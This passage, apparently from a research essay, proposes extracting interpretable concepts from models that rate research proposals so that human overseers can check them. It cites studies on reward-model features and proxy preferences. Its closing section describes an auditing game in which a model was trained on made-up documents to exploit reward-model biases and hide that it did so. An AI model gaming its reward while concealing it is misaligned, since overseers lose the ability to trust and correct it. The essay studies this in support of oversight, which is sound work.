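The closest work to extracting concepts from a research-value model is *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?* (McCoubrey, Salatino and colleagues, 2026), which studies two versions of Gemma 2, a general-purpose model. The researchers had Gemma summarise thousands of computer science papers in three sentences each, and used sparse autoencoders to turn its activations into features. They then trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the features, to tell the most-cited quarter of papers from the least-cited quarter. The tree was right 65% to 72% of the time, depending on the version and layer of Gemma.

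Some of the useful features marked surveys and literature reviews. Others marked the names of popular technologies, such as big data and cloud computing, or an academic style of writing, neither of which would be a good reason to approve a project. The features came from Gemma, but the decision tree used them to predict citations. The study therefore shows which features a citation model could easily learn to use, but not whether any such model uses them.

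Researchers have gone further with reward models, which are closely related to research-value models. Developers train a reward model on people's choices between two answers, then use its scores to train a chatbot. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for the preferences in seven datasets of such choices.

They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate network computes to represent a text, and subtracted one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder with 32 features, about four of them active for each pair, learned how the answers typically differed. GPT-5 described each feature in words, and the researchers kept only the descriptions that helped another model to predict the feature on new pairs. For each remaining feature they fitted

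P(A wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ),

where z measures how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, ℓ is the difference in length, and α, β and γ are fitted numbers. Including ℓ keeps a preference for long answers from passing as something else.

On LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Users often preferred the answer with toxic content. In another dataset, emphasising sustainable options lowered the chance by 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability had little to do with the questions. A description of a feature can therefore be accurate and still suggest the wrong reason for a preference, in this case hostility to environmentalism.

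Movva and colleagues compared the features with the reasons some people had written down for their choices. They found that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. Three outside researchers rated 41 of 47 predictive features as helpful. The features also captured, on average, 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing.

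As a further check, Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choices in the 1,000 LMArena training pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a new reward model. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, with no measurable loss in the model's other abilities. This is good evidence that those pairs shaped what the reward model learned. It does not show why people made the original choices, and Movva and colleagues caution that the features may not have caused them.

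Their features came from embeddings of the answers, not from a reward model's own activations. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* looked inside a 7-billion-parameter reward model and identified the features most responsible for raising and lowering its scores. *SAFER* (2025) identified safety-related features in a reward model and used them to decide which training examples to corrupt or clean. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, which lets researchers trace each score to a few features. A research-value model built this way would be easier to explain if people could understand its features.

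The method of Movva and colleagues would also work on a research-value model whose internals nobody can inspect. Researchers could give the model thousands of pairs of proposals and use its choices as the labels. To justify the extra work, concept extraction would have to find something this method misses, perhaps in the third of a reward model's improvement that the method's features did not capture.

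### An invented pair of proposals

Everything from here on is a proposal that nobody has tried, apart from the results of named studies. The table sets out the substitutions.

| In the AlphaZero study | For a research-value model | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Two versions of AlphaZero that disagree | The model and an earlier checkpoint, or a model of reviewers' scores | Open models to train; few proposals with reviewers' scores |
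| Preferred and rejected continuations | Matched proposals with different scores | Thousands of pairs, mostly from published papers |
| An earlier AlphaZero as the student | A smaller or less trained model | Scientific Judge in several sizes |
| AlphaZero's games and human games | Machine-written and human-written proposals | Both, but they differ in style |
| Grandmasters | Working scientists | Experts who have judged proposals, but no lessons |

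The two proposals in this example, and all their scores, are invented. Both aim to make a language model admit when it does not know an answer. The check-first proposal is to spend a week testing whether a small model's activations differ between questions it can answer and questions it cannot. If they don't, the project stops. The build-first proposal is to spend three months training a large model on 100,000 new examples and to test the idea only at the end. An invented research-value model assigns a probability of 0.8 to the check-first proposal being better.

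### Choosing pairs that divide two models

Researchers could replace the two versions of AlphaZero with a research-value model and an earlier checkpoint of it (a copy saved part-way through training) to find preferences that the model learned late. Comparing the research-value model with a model trained to predict human reviewers' scores would be more useful to overseers, because it would show where the research-value model departs from ordinary expert judgement. If the reviewer model scores the build-first proposal higher because that proposal promises more, the pair goes into the collection.

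Some of the data for a reviewer model exists. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs 1,099 proposals from submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and labels them with reviewers' scores for soundness. These are enough to test a reviewer model but probably too few to train a good one. Both models should start from the same base model and learn from similar texts. Otherwise they might disagree for reasons unrelated to reviewers.

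It is hard to predict how often the two models would disagree. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) reports that review scores at another machine-learning conference, ICML 2023, did not identify the most-cited papers. But Scientific Judge, which was trained only on citations, picked the paper with the better reviews in 88.5% of 611 ICLR pairs. A model trained on citations and one trained on reviews may therefore mostly agree, except in a few important cases.

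The research-value model would also be wrong in many of the disagreements. Suppose it predicts outcomes correctly for 77% of pairs and the reviewer model for 60%, and their errors are independent. They would disagree on about 45% of pairs, and the research-value model would be wrong in 31% of those. A vector fitted to one of those pairs could represent an error. Researchers could remove these pairs by using completed projects, whose outcomes are known, but then they wouldn't be studying the new proposals that overseers have to judge.

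### Fitting a vector to the preference

The two continuations in the chess study start from the same position, so the proposals in a pair should at least have the same goal. Wen and colleagues' pairs meet this requirement, and Baig and colleagues also have suitable material because they used a language model to write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions.

The existing models create a difficulty here. Wen and colleagues' system and Scientific Judge each take both options as a single input, so their activations describe the pair. The chess method needs activations for each option separately. Researchers would first have to train a model that gives each proposal its own score r, as developers do for reward models, using

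P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

A preference of 0.8 for the check-first proposal means that its score is higher by ln 4, or about 1.39.

Researchers would also need access to the model's activations. GPT-4.1 is a closed model, so outsiders cannot read its activations. Tong and colleagues built Scientific Judge from open models, which makes it easier to study, but it predicts citations rather than experimental results.

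A language model computes activations for every word or part of a word, so a long proposal produces more activations than a short one. To handle this, McCoubrey and colleagues averaged activations over summaries with the same number of sentences. But a summary might leave out the week of checking that explains the preference.

A pair of proposals gives only one inequality, which a random vector would satisfy half the time, whereas a pair of chess continuations gave several. Researchers could get more inequalities by rewriting each proposal in several ways and requiring every version of the preferred one to score higher than every version of the other. Three versions of each would give nine.

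Rewriting would also guard against vectors that track style. Suppose a layer has three activations, and subtracting the build-first proposal's activations from the check-first proposal's gives (1, 0, 2). The researchers don't know that the first activation responds to an early test that could end the project, and the third to short, confident sentences. If the vector v must give this difference a score of at least 1, the solution with the smallest total weight is (0, 0, 0.5). It uses only the third activation because the proposals differ most there, so it represents writing style.

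Now suppose a language model rewrites each proposal in the other's style. The difference becomes (1, 0, −2), and (0, 0, 0.5) scores −1 on it. The smallest vector that scores at least 1 on both differences is (1, 0, 0), which represents the early test. This works only if the rewriting doesn't change the content, so people would have to check a sample of the rewritten proposals.

### Is it only style or fashion?

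Style is one of many things that could mislead the method. *PaperScorer* (2026) predicted acceptance at ICLR with 61.1% accuracy from a weighted sum of superficial counts, such as a paper's length and number of references. Longer papers did better, but papers with longer sentences did worse. *From Newborn to Impact* (2025) predicts citations from the prestige of the venue, the quality of the writing and the popularity of the topic. It measures popularity by the number of papers that used the same keywords in the previous year, and researchers could match proposals on that measure.

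Published abstracts pose another problem because they usually report results. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) found that citations were easier to predict from a title and abstract than from the hypothesis alone, although the hypothesis gave better predictions than guessing. A vector from Scientific Judge could therefore represent impressive results, which a proposal doesn't have yet. The vectors should come from descriptions without results, like those Wen and colleagues used.

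Even well-matched pairs of proposals can give misleading results. When Baig and colleagues showed models the question that two proposals answered, the models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs. The order of the proposals also changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. A model that scores each proposal separately would avoid the order effect but not the excess weight on directness.

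Wen and colleagues' checks for shortcuts could be used to test for all of this. They repeatedly had a language model describe how the ideas their system preferred differed from the ones it rejected, and kept 289 differences. For each one, they compared the system's accuracy on pairs where the difference pointed to the winner with its accuracy on pairs where the difference pointed to the loser. Accuracy averaged 81.3% on the first kind of pair and 68.5% on the second. If the system had relied entirely on one of these differences, it would have been wrong whenever that difference pointed to the loser. The gap still suggests some reliance on such cues, or on things that accompany them. One of the largest gaps, 81.6% against 61.2%, was for a focus on new conceptual frameworks.

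Researchers could test a concept vector the same way. They would collect pairs in which the check-first proposal is longer or less fashionable than the other, and see whether the vector still gives it the higher score. To test whether the model uses the concept, they would then remove the vector from the activations, as suggested earlier for chess. If the preference for the check-first proposal fell from 0.8 to about 0.5, and removing random directions hardly changed it, the early test would be a faithful explanation of this choice.

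### Teaching a weaker model

For the teachability filter, researchers need a student model that can judge research but lacks the concept. Tong and colleagues trained versions of Scientific Judge with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters from one family of models. The versions' accuracy ranged from 61.9% to 81.5%. A smaller version or an earlier checkpoint could serve as the student.

Schut and colleagues' rule that the student must agree with the teacher on fewer than 20% of a concept's prototypes would not work for a model that chooses between two proposals. In chess, a position usually offers dozens of moves, so such low agreement suggests that the student lacks the concept. With only two proposals, a student that chose at random would agree half the time, and one that agreed less than 20% of the time would have a strong preference for the proposals the teacher rejected. A better rule would require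 agreement near 50% on the concept's pairs and much higher agreement on other pairs.

Suppose the student initially gives the check-first proposal a probability of 0.5. It then trains on the research-value model's preferences for other pairs with the same concept, and the researchers test it on a new pair from a different field. In this pair, also invented, both proposals concern battery materials, but one tests whether a compound is stable before anyone builds a battery from it. If the student now prefers that proposal, and students trained on random pairs do not, the prototypes have taught it something that applies beyond the original field. The researchers use a different field because the student might otherwise learn to look for a phrase such as "the project stops".

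Preferences learned in one field can carry over to others to some extent. When Tong and colleagues trained Scientific Judge only on computer science papers, its accuracy rose from 79.9% to 83.3% on mathematics pairs and from 64.4% to 70.9% on physics pairs. Training on all fields produced larger gains.

A student could also fail for reasons unrelated to the concept. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, on the same pairs they used for GPT-4.1, and its accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 53.7%. They suspect it lacked both reasoning ability and knowledge of recent research. A filter based on such a weak student might discard the most advanced concepts.

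### Is the concept new to scientists?

Schut and colleagues' novelty score compares AlphaZero's games with human games, but a research-value model does not produce research. The closest substitute for AlphaZero's games may be the ideas from Scientific Thinker, a model that Tong and colleagues trained to propose ideas that Scientific Judge would prefer. Researchers could compare the activations produced by these ideas with those produced by human ideas.

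This comparison could easily mislead, because the vectors might fit the machine's ideas better only because machines write differently from people or have less varied ideas. *IdeaTaste* (2026) analysed more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents and found that the agents fell well short of human communities in research taste, and that generating up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap.

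It may be better to measure how much of a concept vector can be explained by named criteria. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang et al., 2026) scored proposals in quantum research on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. Researchers could find a vector for each criterion and try to rebuild the concept vector by combining them. A large remaining error would show that the concept is not just a mixture of the six.

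The early-test concept might pass this check because none of the six criteria mentions it, even though scientists have long known to try a cheap experiment before an expensive one. Overseers could still benefit from learning that the model relies on it.

Fan and colleagues' system is an alternative to extraction. It predicts a researcher's preference from a weighted sum of the differences in score on the six criteria, adjusted by written rules, so anyone can see which criterion or rule decided a comparison. But a language model assigns the scores, and it may be as hard as before to find out why it gave a high score for depth. The system is also unlikely to reveal a concept that nobody has named, because it uses only named criteria and written rules.

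### Teaching working scientists

Scientists would go through the same test, lesson and second test as the grandmasters, but with pairs of proposals instead of puzzles. A scientist might choose the proposal that starts by building in the first test. After the lesson, the researchers would check whether the same scientist chose the battery project that begins with the stability test.

Four pairs per concept, the number the grandmasters had, would be too few to rule out guessing. A scientist who guessed would get at least three of four right 31% of the time, but at least 15 of 20 only 2% of the time. Wen and colleagues' experts took an average of 9.1 minutes per judgement, so 20 pairs would take about three hours in each test.

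The lesson would need more material than in chess, where the grandmasters could follow AlphaZero's continuation and see why its move worked. A research-value model may supply only a preference between two projects, so researchers could add an account of what happened when people carried them out. They would then need a control group that studied outcomes for pairs unrelated to the concept, to separate learning the concept from the general benefit of seeing how projects turn out. They should also score the answers against the actual outcomes, not the model's choices.

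Experts often disagree about proposals. In Baig and colleagues' study, researchers' initial preferences between proposals for the same question matched other researchers' only 53% of the time. After they discussed the proposals in pairs, agreement was 68% among judgements made with strong confidence. Fan and colleagues found that researchers sometimes had opposite preferences about the same pair, especially when each proposal was better on different criteria. A scientist might therefore understand why the model prefers the check-first proposal and still choose the three-month project, which will probably fail but could be more valuable if it succeeds.

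## Where does the comparison between chess and research fail?

Applying the method to research would raise difficulties that chess avoids. Schut and colleagues say they chose chess partly because centuries of play have produced a well-defined body of human knowledge to compare with a machine's. They add that the usefulness of an idea is easier to judge in chess than at the frontier of science or medicine.

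Some differences between chess and research only make the method more expensive, because research results take longer to arrive and fewer people can judge them. Others would remain even with unlimited money, because they undermine the inference from "the model rates projects with this property higher" to "this property makes research more valuable". People disagree about what is valuable, proposals leave out much of what decides whether a project succeeds, what is already known keeps changing, and rejected projects leave few records. A model that judges research would also be trained on human writing, which mainly makes it harder to show that a concept is new.

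### Slow and scarce results

The rules of chess settled the result of every game AlphaZero trained on. Research offers far fewer results to learn from. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* uses a larger collection than Wen and colleagues did, but still has only 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 leaderboards, which are public tables that rank methods by their scores on a shared test. This shortage matters less for extracting concepts than for training. AlphaZero needed millions of games to become strong, but Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in fewer than 4,000 positions.

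Researchers can also avoid much of the waiting by training a model on older projects and testing it on newer ones whose results are already published, as Wen and colleagues did. This works well in machine learning, where a new method gets a score as soon as somebody runs it on a benchmark. A model that judges proposals for new drugs would have to learn from projects that began many years ago, when the field was different.

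Research results contain more mistakes, too. Wen and colleagues paid students to check the test pairs by hand. When other students rechecked samples of 400 pairs, they found errors in 11% of them in the first round and 2.5% in the fourth. Nobody checked the training pairs this way. The most common error was over which result counted as winning. For example, a high rate of successful attacks is good in a paper about attacking chatbots but bad in one about defending them.

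More checking would correct these labels, since anyone can find out a paper's aim by reading it. It is harder to determine whether that aim was worth pursuing.

### Mathematics as an intermediate case

A computer can check a mathematical proof about as decisively as it can confirm a checkmate, but it cannot check whether the theorem was worth proving. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers by one of its models, with results on 372 open problems. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Many of the papers came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof.

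Lean checks that a proof is valid for the statement in the code, but people still have to check that the statement is the one they wanted. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a coded version that looks right but also allows zero, so a = b = c = 0 makes it false. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, and its Lean code covers only a corollary.

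Reading the statement carefully solves that problem, but it isn't enough to judge how much the theorem matters. Leech and colleagues rate each result's significance, originality, practical use and value for later work separately. In one result, the model proved that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Leech and colleagues call the result's significance unprecedented and its practical use "none".

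Mathematicians disagreed about the release as a whole. One quoted in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) thought that a human who had done the same would immediately win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. But Xiaolei Wu reported in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that others had claimed the solved problems in their own fields were not so important. Henry Wilton wrote in the same collection that open problems have the value mathematicians have given them.

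Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses a program to check answers to its collection of open problems, but mathematicians decide how notable each problem is. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, a problem in the lowest of four tiers must be at least ten years old and have occupied at least two independent teams. A problem is in the next tier if a strong researcher would be happy for their typical work to be as good as its solution. Even the three mathematicians on the editorial board have different tastes, and one of them, Daniel Litt, says he does "not care for" some of the problems.

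A chess move can win the game whether or not anyone understands it, but in mathematics understanding is another part of the value that a proof checker cannot measure. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, reject the comparison between mathematics and games like chess and Go. They argue that a certified answer is not yet a solution, because mathematicians also want a proof they can understand and use elsewhere. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, likewise says that the main value of a solution is the insight it provides.

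Suppose researchers trained a model to predict which problems will yield machine-checked proofs, and extracted a concept from it. The concept might fully explain why the model expects a problem to be solved, but an overseer would still have to decide whether solving it is worthwhile. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) includes a declaration in which 25 Fields Medal winners make a related complaint. They say that AI companies' push to solve problems as a benchmark harms mathematics, and that the companies' goals differ from those of mathematicians.

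Later use by other researchers would be a better target than a checked proof, and it sometimes happens quickly. In 2026 an AI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine reports that within days, mathematicians had used related techniques to solve other important problems. But Thomas Bloom, another member of Epoch AI's board, warns that it may take years or decades to see how important a solution is. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's October results, but had no doubt that some would follow once mathematicians understood the ideas. Early use is good evidence that a result matters, but a lack of it is only weak evidence that the result doesn't.

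Researchers could also train separate models on benchmark results, citations and later use, and keep only the concepts that appear in all three models. This would filter out some quirks of each measure, but not a bias they share, such as a preference for fashionable topics. It could also discard a concept that matters only for the measure people care about most.

### What a proposal leaves out

A chess position, with a few facts about the moves that led to it, determines the result under best play. Scientific Judge, the citation model of Tong and colleagues, receives only two titles and two abstracts. It has no information about the team's skill or equipment, or about whether another laboratory is about to publish the same thing.

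A model can still predict well by using properties of the text that tend to accompany the missing causes. Suppose 80 of 100 proposals from experienced teams include an early test that could end the project, the invented concept from earlier, compared with 20 of 100 from newcomers. Suppose also that experienced teams succeed 60% of the time and newcomers 20%, and that the test doesn't affect success.

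The proposals with an early test would then have 48 successes from experienced teams and 4 from newcomers, a success rate of 52%. Those without one would have 12 and 16, a rate of 28%. A model given only the text would correctly predict more success for proposals with an early test. The concept would faithfully explain the model's preference and would still predict success on new proposals. But newcomers who added an early test to their plans would be no more likely to succeed.

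Comparing ideas that share the missing causes can reduce this problem. Wen and colleagues paired ideas only from the same paper, because results from different papers may differ for reasons unrelated to the ideas, such as how each team prepared its data. The same team usually tested both ideas in a pair, so its skill cannot easily explain why one did better.

This creates another imbalance, though, because a paper often compares its authors' own idea with rival ideas. Wen and colleagues note that papers describe the rivals briefly and perhaps with bias, so they looked up each rival's original paper to write a fuller description. But a paper's authors may also have worked harder to make their own method succeed, and a fuller description of the rival cannot correct for that.

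To check for bias towards prestige, Wen and colleagues added the names of ten famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing ideas. The system's accuracy held up, so it does not simply favour famous names, although it could still infer from the text what kind of team had the idea.

Researchers can also add some of the missing information to the input. On 600 test pairs, GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning scored 42.0% with nothing added, 38.8% with the abstracts of related papers and 53.0% with summaries of the full papers. Scores can fall well below 50% because Wen and colleagues counted a prediction as wrong if it changed with the order of the ideas. But published papers describe finished work, and a proposal's value may depend on what other teams are doing now.

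Researchers could test whether an early test helps by adding one to a randomly chosen half of a set of proposals and comparing the results. More data of the same kind would not settle the question, because every additional proposal would be missing the same information. Such an experiment is affordable for small machine-learning projects, but much less so for a clinical trial or a telescope.

### A frontier that moves

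The value of a research project depends on what others have already done, whereas a good plan in a chess position remains good under best play however many people know it. In October 2026 the proof that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8 was a landmark, and lowering the 7/8 to 3/4 would have been an excellent project. By December, *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) listed proofs of the generalized Riemann hypothesis among recent AI results. That hypothesis implies that all the zeta function's nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, so the 3/4 bound was no longer worth pursuing.

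The standard of value can change as well. Braverman argues that proving a hard theorem used to be a fairly reliable sign of significant work, but no longer is now that machines can produce proofs easily. He compares the change to what would happen to the price of gold if someone discovered how to make it by alchemy. A research-value model trained on older records might have learned to favour difficult proofs because difficulty used to accompany importance, and that concept could be a poor guide to current projects.

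Wen and colleagues' results suggest that such concepts need not become outdated quickly. Their system predicted well which of two ideas would win, even on pairs that included ideas up to about a year newer than any in its training data. It was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won, so it had not just learned that newer methods are better. To measure how long a concept stays useful, researchers could find its vector using projects up to a certain year, then test it separately on projects from each later year. If its performance declined steadily, overseers could use those results to decide when to stop relying on it.

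Old projects cannot show what happens once people act on the model's preferences, because nobody was following the model when those projects began. A week-long test of an unexplored question may be very valuable the first time, but if ten laboratories follow the same model and run the same test, most will learn little that the first did not. The concept would then have stopped predicting value because people used it. Detecting this requires continually comparing the model's predictions with new results, including results from projects it did not recommend.

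### Training on human writing

AlphaZero learned without human games, so researchers could argue that any human concept in its activations was there because it helped the network play, and that a concept missing from human games might be new to people. Neither argument applies directly to a research-value model built on a language model. Such a model has learned from textbooks, papers and scientists' advice about choosing projects, so it may represent "elegance", for example, only because people write about it.

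Comparing the model with itself before it was trained on outcomes would restore part of the first argument. In Wen and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 did no better than guessing until they trained it on pairs labelled only with the winner. If a concept affected the model's choices only after this training, it would probably do so because it helps to predict outcomes, even if the model first learned it from human writing.

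The second argument is harder to defend, since training on outcomes may only have given more weight to an idea that somebody had already written down. The novelty score might also be the wrong measure for research. Epoch AI's Bloom wrote earlier in 2026 that AI's progress in mathematics had so far used existing ideas, often in creative and unexpected ways. For instance, the counterexample to the unit distance conjecture applied deep results from class field theory, a branch of number theory, to a problem in combinatorics. Everything it used was already in the human literature, so a comparison with human writing could easily classify the idea as familiar, even though nobody had successfully applied those results to this problem.

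It may not matter much to an overseer whether an extracted concept is new to people, because a model can also make a surprising recommendation by giving unexpected weight to a familiar reason. Training a model on human writing weakens the claim that its concepts are unknown to people, but those concepts can still explain why it prefers one project to another.

### Projects that nobody ran

AlphaZero's tree search provides many rejected continuations for every move, each with a value and a visit count. A funder who chooses between two proposals rarely learns how the rejected one would have turned out. The losing ideas in Wen and colleagues' pairs were tested, but they include only ideas that somebody thought worth reporting in a paper. Wen and colleagues also left out ties.

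A concept can look better than it is when failures are missing from the data. Suppose 100 teams with different ideas each spend 13 weeks building a full system, and 30 succeed. Another 100 teams with equally good ideas begin with a one-week test. After the test, 70 teams stop and the other 30 build the full system. Of those 30, 21 succeed, so the test stopped nine projects that would have succeeded.

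If teams that stop after a week publish nothing, the published success rate is 70% with the early test and 30% without it. Among all projects, the rates are 21% and 30%. The early test is still the better policy if time is scarce, because teams that use it spend about 23 weeks per success (490 in total), while the others spend about 43 (1,300 in total). But a model trained on the published record, however many papers it included, would wrongly learn that early tests make projects succeed more often.

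AI systems that do research could provide the missing records because they can log every attempt. OpenAI's model produced results on only about 9% of the problems it tried, and the roughly 3,600 other attempts would be an unusually large record of failure. However, Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. Wilton argues in Proofs and Prompts that any serious scientific discussion of these tools requires OpenAI to disclose how it selected the problems and how often attempts failed.

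In chess, the values of the rejected continuations are only AlphaZero's estimates, and nobody played most of them to the end of the game. Research has far fewer rejected alternatives, but the evidence about some of them is better, because researchers have run both ideas in some pairs and measured each result. Funders could add to this evidence by supporting a small random sample of the proposals they would otherwise reject.

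### Who can judge the examples?

Scientists can make a quick judgement about a pair of ideas in roughly the ten minutes that most of the grandmasters had for a puzzle, but the grandmasters can achieve more in that time. They have studied the same game for most of their lives, and they can often tell whether a move works after a few minutes of calculation. The experts in Wen and colleagues' study did no better than guessing, even when they voted.

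The experts did not agree much with each other either. Wen and colleagues report that an individual's answer matched the majority of the five experts 75.1% of the time, and compare this with agreement among conference reviewers. But each expert's own answer counts towards the majority, so some agreement is guaranteed. Five people tossing coins would match their own majority about 69% of the time. Experts who agree so little may be hard to teach with examples alone, because they may notice different things in the same pair.

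A thorough judgement takes much longer. Wilton expects it to take months to go through the proofs of the problems he cares about. Cohn says that people have to explore ideas for themselves to understand them deeply, and can't do so by passively absorbing an explanation. A chess pupil can explore by trying other moves, but a scientist may have to run the project.

Specialisation makes this harder. Roman Sauer, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, has a favourite technique that replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, in his view, "could not be farther apart". He could recognise the common idea because it was his own. The prototypes of an unnamed concept might be spread just as widely, and perhaps no single scientist could judge them all. Braverman estimates that the US has roughly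 8,000 academic research mathematicians, so each subfield may have only a handful of suitable judges.

Choosing examples for scientists would also be difficult. They will already know the outcomes of many older projects in their field, and the newest projects have no results yet. Wen and colleagues excluded three of their 225 judgements because the experts had read about both ideas.

These differences make the study harder to run, but they don't undermine the inference. Researchers could recruit several specialists for each field, give them more time, and use unpublished projects with known results. If people from different fields then learned the same concept from different examples, that would be stronger evidence than the grandmaster study provides, because a habit shared within one field could not explain the result.

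### Reasons that are already in words

Preferences may be harder to explain in chess than in research. AlphaZero does not use language, and chess players have no established words for many of the patterns in its activations. A research proposal usually contains arguments for its approach, and reviewers reply in the same language. If a concept vector seems to represent an early test that could end the project, any scientist in the field can read a new proposal and say whether it includes such a test. A description of that vector is therefore easier to check than a description of one of the concepts taught to grandmasters.

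A research-value model can also write out reasons for its choices. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* reports that models trained to do this chose the better idea 71.35% of the time, compared with 61.10% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. Written reasoning did not help in Wen and colleagues' study. They suspect this was because GPT-4.1 generated its own examples of reasoning while it was still close to guessing, so the examples were often unsound. Even when a model's choices are accurate, its written reasons may not be what produced those choices.

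Explaining an unfamiliar reason may still require new words. Schut and colleagues didn't need them because chess champions are so good at learning an idea from examples. Familiar reasons may therefore be easier to explain in research than in chess, and unfamiliar ones harder.

Mathematics already has examples of reasoning written in a precise language that people struggle to use. Cohn finds current AI models much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions, which are often cryptic and needlessly complicated even when they contain important new ideas. According to Xena, Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long. A computer with enough memory can check every line, but a person who wanted to know why the theorem is true would need a much shorter explanation.

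## Would overseers who learned the concepts catch a bad preference?

Scientists who learned a model's concepts might only become better at agreeing with it. The grandmaster study scored players on whether they chose AlphaZero's move, which is reasonable when the machine plays much better than any person. But even such a machine can be wrong, and people have exploited blind spots in superhuman Go programs. Wen and colleagues' system misjudged nearly a quarter of its test pairs, so overseers of such a model would also have to recognise its mistakes.

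The grandmasters got no practice at catching bad preferences, because their puzzles left out positions where AlphaZero's evaluation looked unreliable. Leaving those positions out makes sense for a chess lesson, but an overseer most needs to learn from cases like them.

### Agreement and judgement

In an invented example, scientists judge 40 pairs of research proposals before a lesson and 40 similar pairs after it. For each pair, they say which project the model prefers and which project is better. After the lesson, they are much better at predicting the model's choice (31 pairs correct, up from 22) but barely better at judging the research itself (22 pairs correct, up from 21).

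The lesson may even have done harm. Suppose the scientists give the same answer to both questions, and the model is right equally often in the two sets. With only two options, a scientist agrees with the model when both are right or both are wrong. If agreement rises by nine pairs and correct answers rise by one, the scientists must have gained five correct answers where the model is right and lost four where it is wrong. If the model is right about 25 pairs in each set, the correct answers could be:

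| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 25 pairs where the model is right | 14 | 19 |
| 15 pairs where the model is wrong | 7 | 3 |
| All 40 pairs | 21 | 22 |

Someone who accepted every recommendation would be right on 25 of the 40 pairs, so these scientists should not overrule the model on their own. Their disagreements could still be useful if they showed which recommendations to investigate. Before the lesson, the scientists disagreed with the model on 18 pairs, and it was wrong on seven of them, or 39%. Picking pairs at random would do almost as well, since the model is wrong on 37.5% of all pairs. After the lesson, they disagreed on only nine pairs, and the model was wrong on three of them, or 33%.

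Nobody knows whether lessons would affect real scientists this way. A study could find out by reporting the scientists' accuracy separately for the pairs that the model got wrong, because a single agreement score would not show it.

### Four uses of a concept

An overseer might use an extracted concept to predict the model's choices, spot a preference for a misleading proxy, correct the model, or make better judgements without the model. Each use needs different evidence. A proxy here is something the model favours because it used to accompany good results, such as a fashionable topic.

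| Use | Must the concept affect the model's choices? | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting choices | No | Overseers predict the model's choices on new pairs |
| Spotting a misleading proxy | Yes | Removing the concept changes choices, and the property does not lead to better projects |
| Correcting the model | Yes | The preference disappears on new pairs, and predictions of real outcomes do not suffer |
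| Improving one's own judgement | No | Overseers pick better projects, including where the model is wrong |

Predicting the model's choices requires the least understanding of it. An overseer who thinks the model favours early tests may predict its choices well even if the model is responding to a writing style that usually accompanies them. Accurate predictions are enough to notice when a new version of the model starts choosing differently, but not to explain why.

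An overseer needs evidence about both the model and the world to spot a misleading proxy. The most useful evidence comes from pairs of projects in which the proxy favors the one that turned out worse, such as a fashionable project that failed and an unfashionable one that succeeded. If the model keeps choosing the fashionable project, and stops when researchers remove the concept of fashionability from its activations, the overseer has found a bad preference. One such pair would not be enough, because fashion could still be a reasonable guide in some fields.

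Before correcting the model, overseers also need to check whether the preference is useful. One that looks like a prejudice may be, and removing it would then make the model's predictions worse.

A concept can improve people's judgement even if it played no part in the model's choices. For example, if early tests save time, scientists benefit from knowing this, whatever led them to look for it.

### Searching for a planted flaw

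Researchers have tested whether auditors can spot a bad preference in chatbots, but not in models that judge research. In an auditing game, one team trains a flaw into a model, and auditors try to find it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues proposed these games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) as a way to measure what audits miss.

The model's flaw in their game was a preference for a misleading proxy. Its motive was to do whatever a reward model would score highly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model, a variant of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, acquired this preference. The model's training included made-up documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with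 chocolate and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so. To win, auditors had to find the motive behind this odd behaviour.

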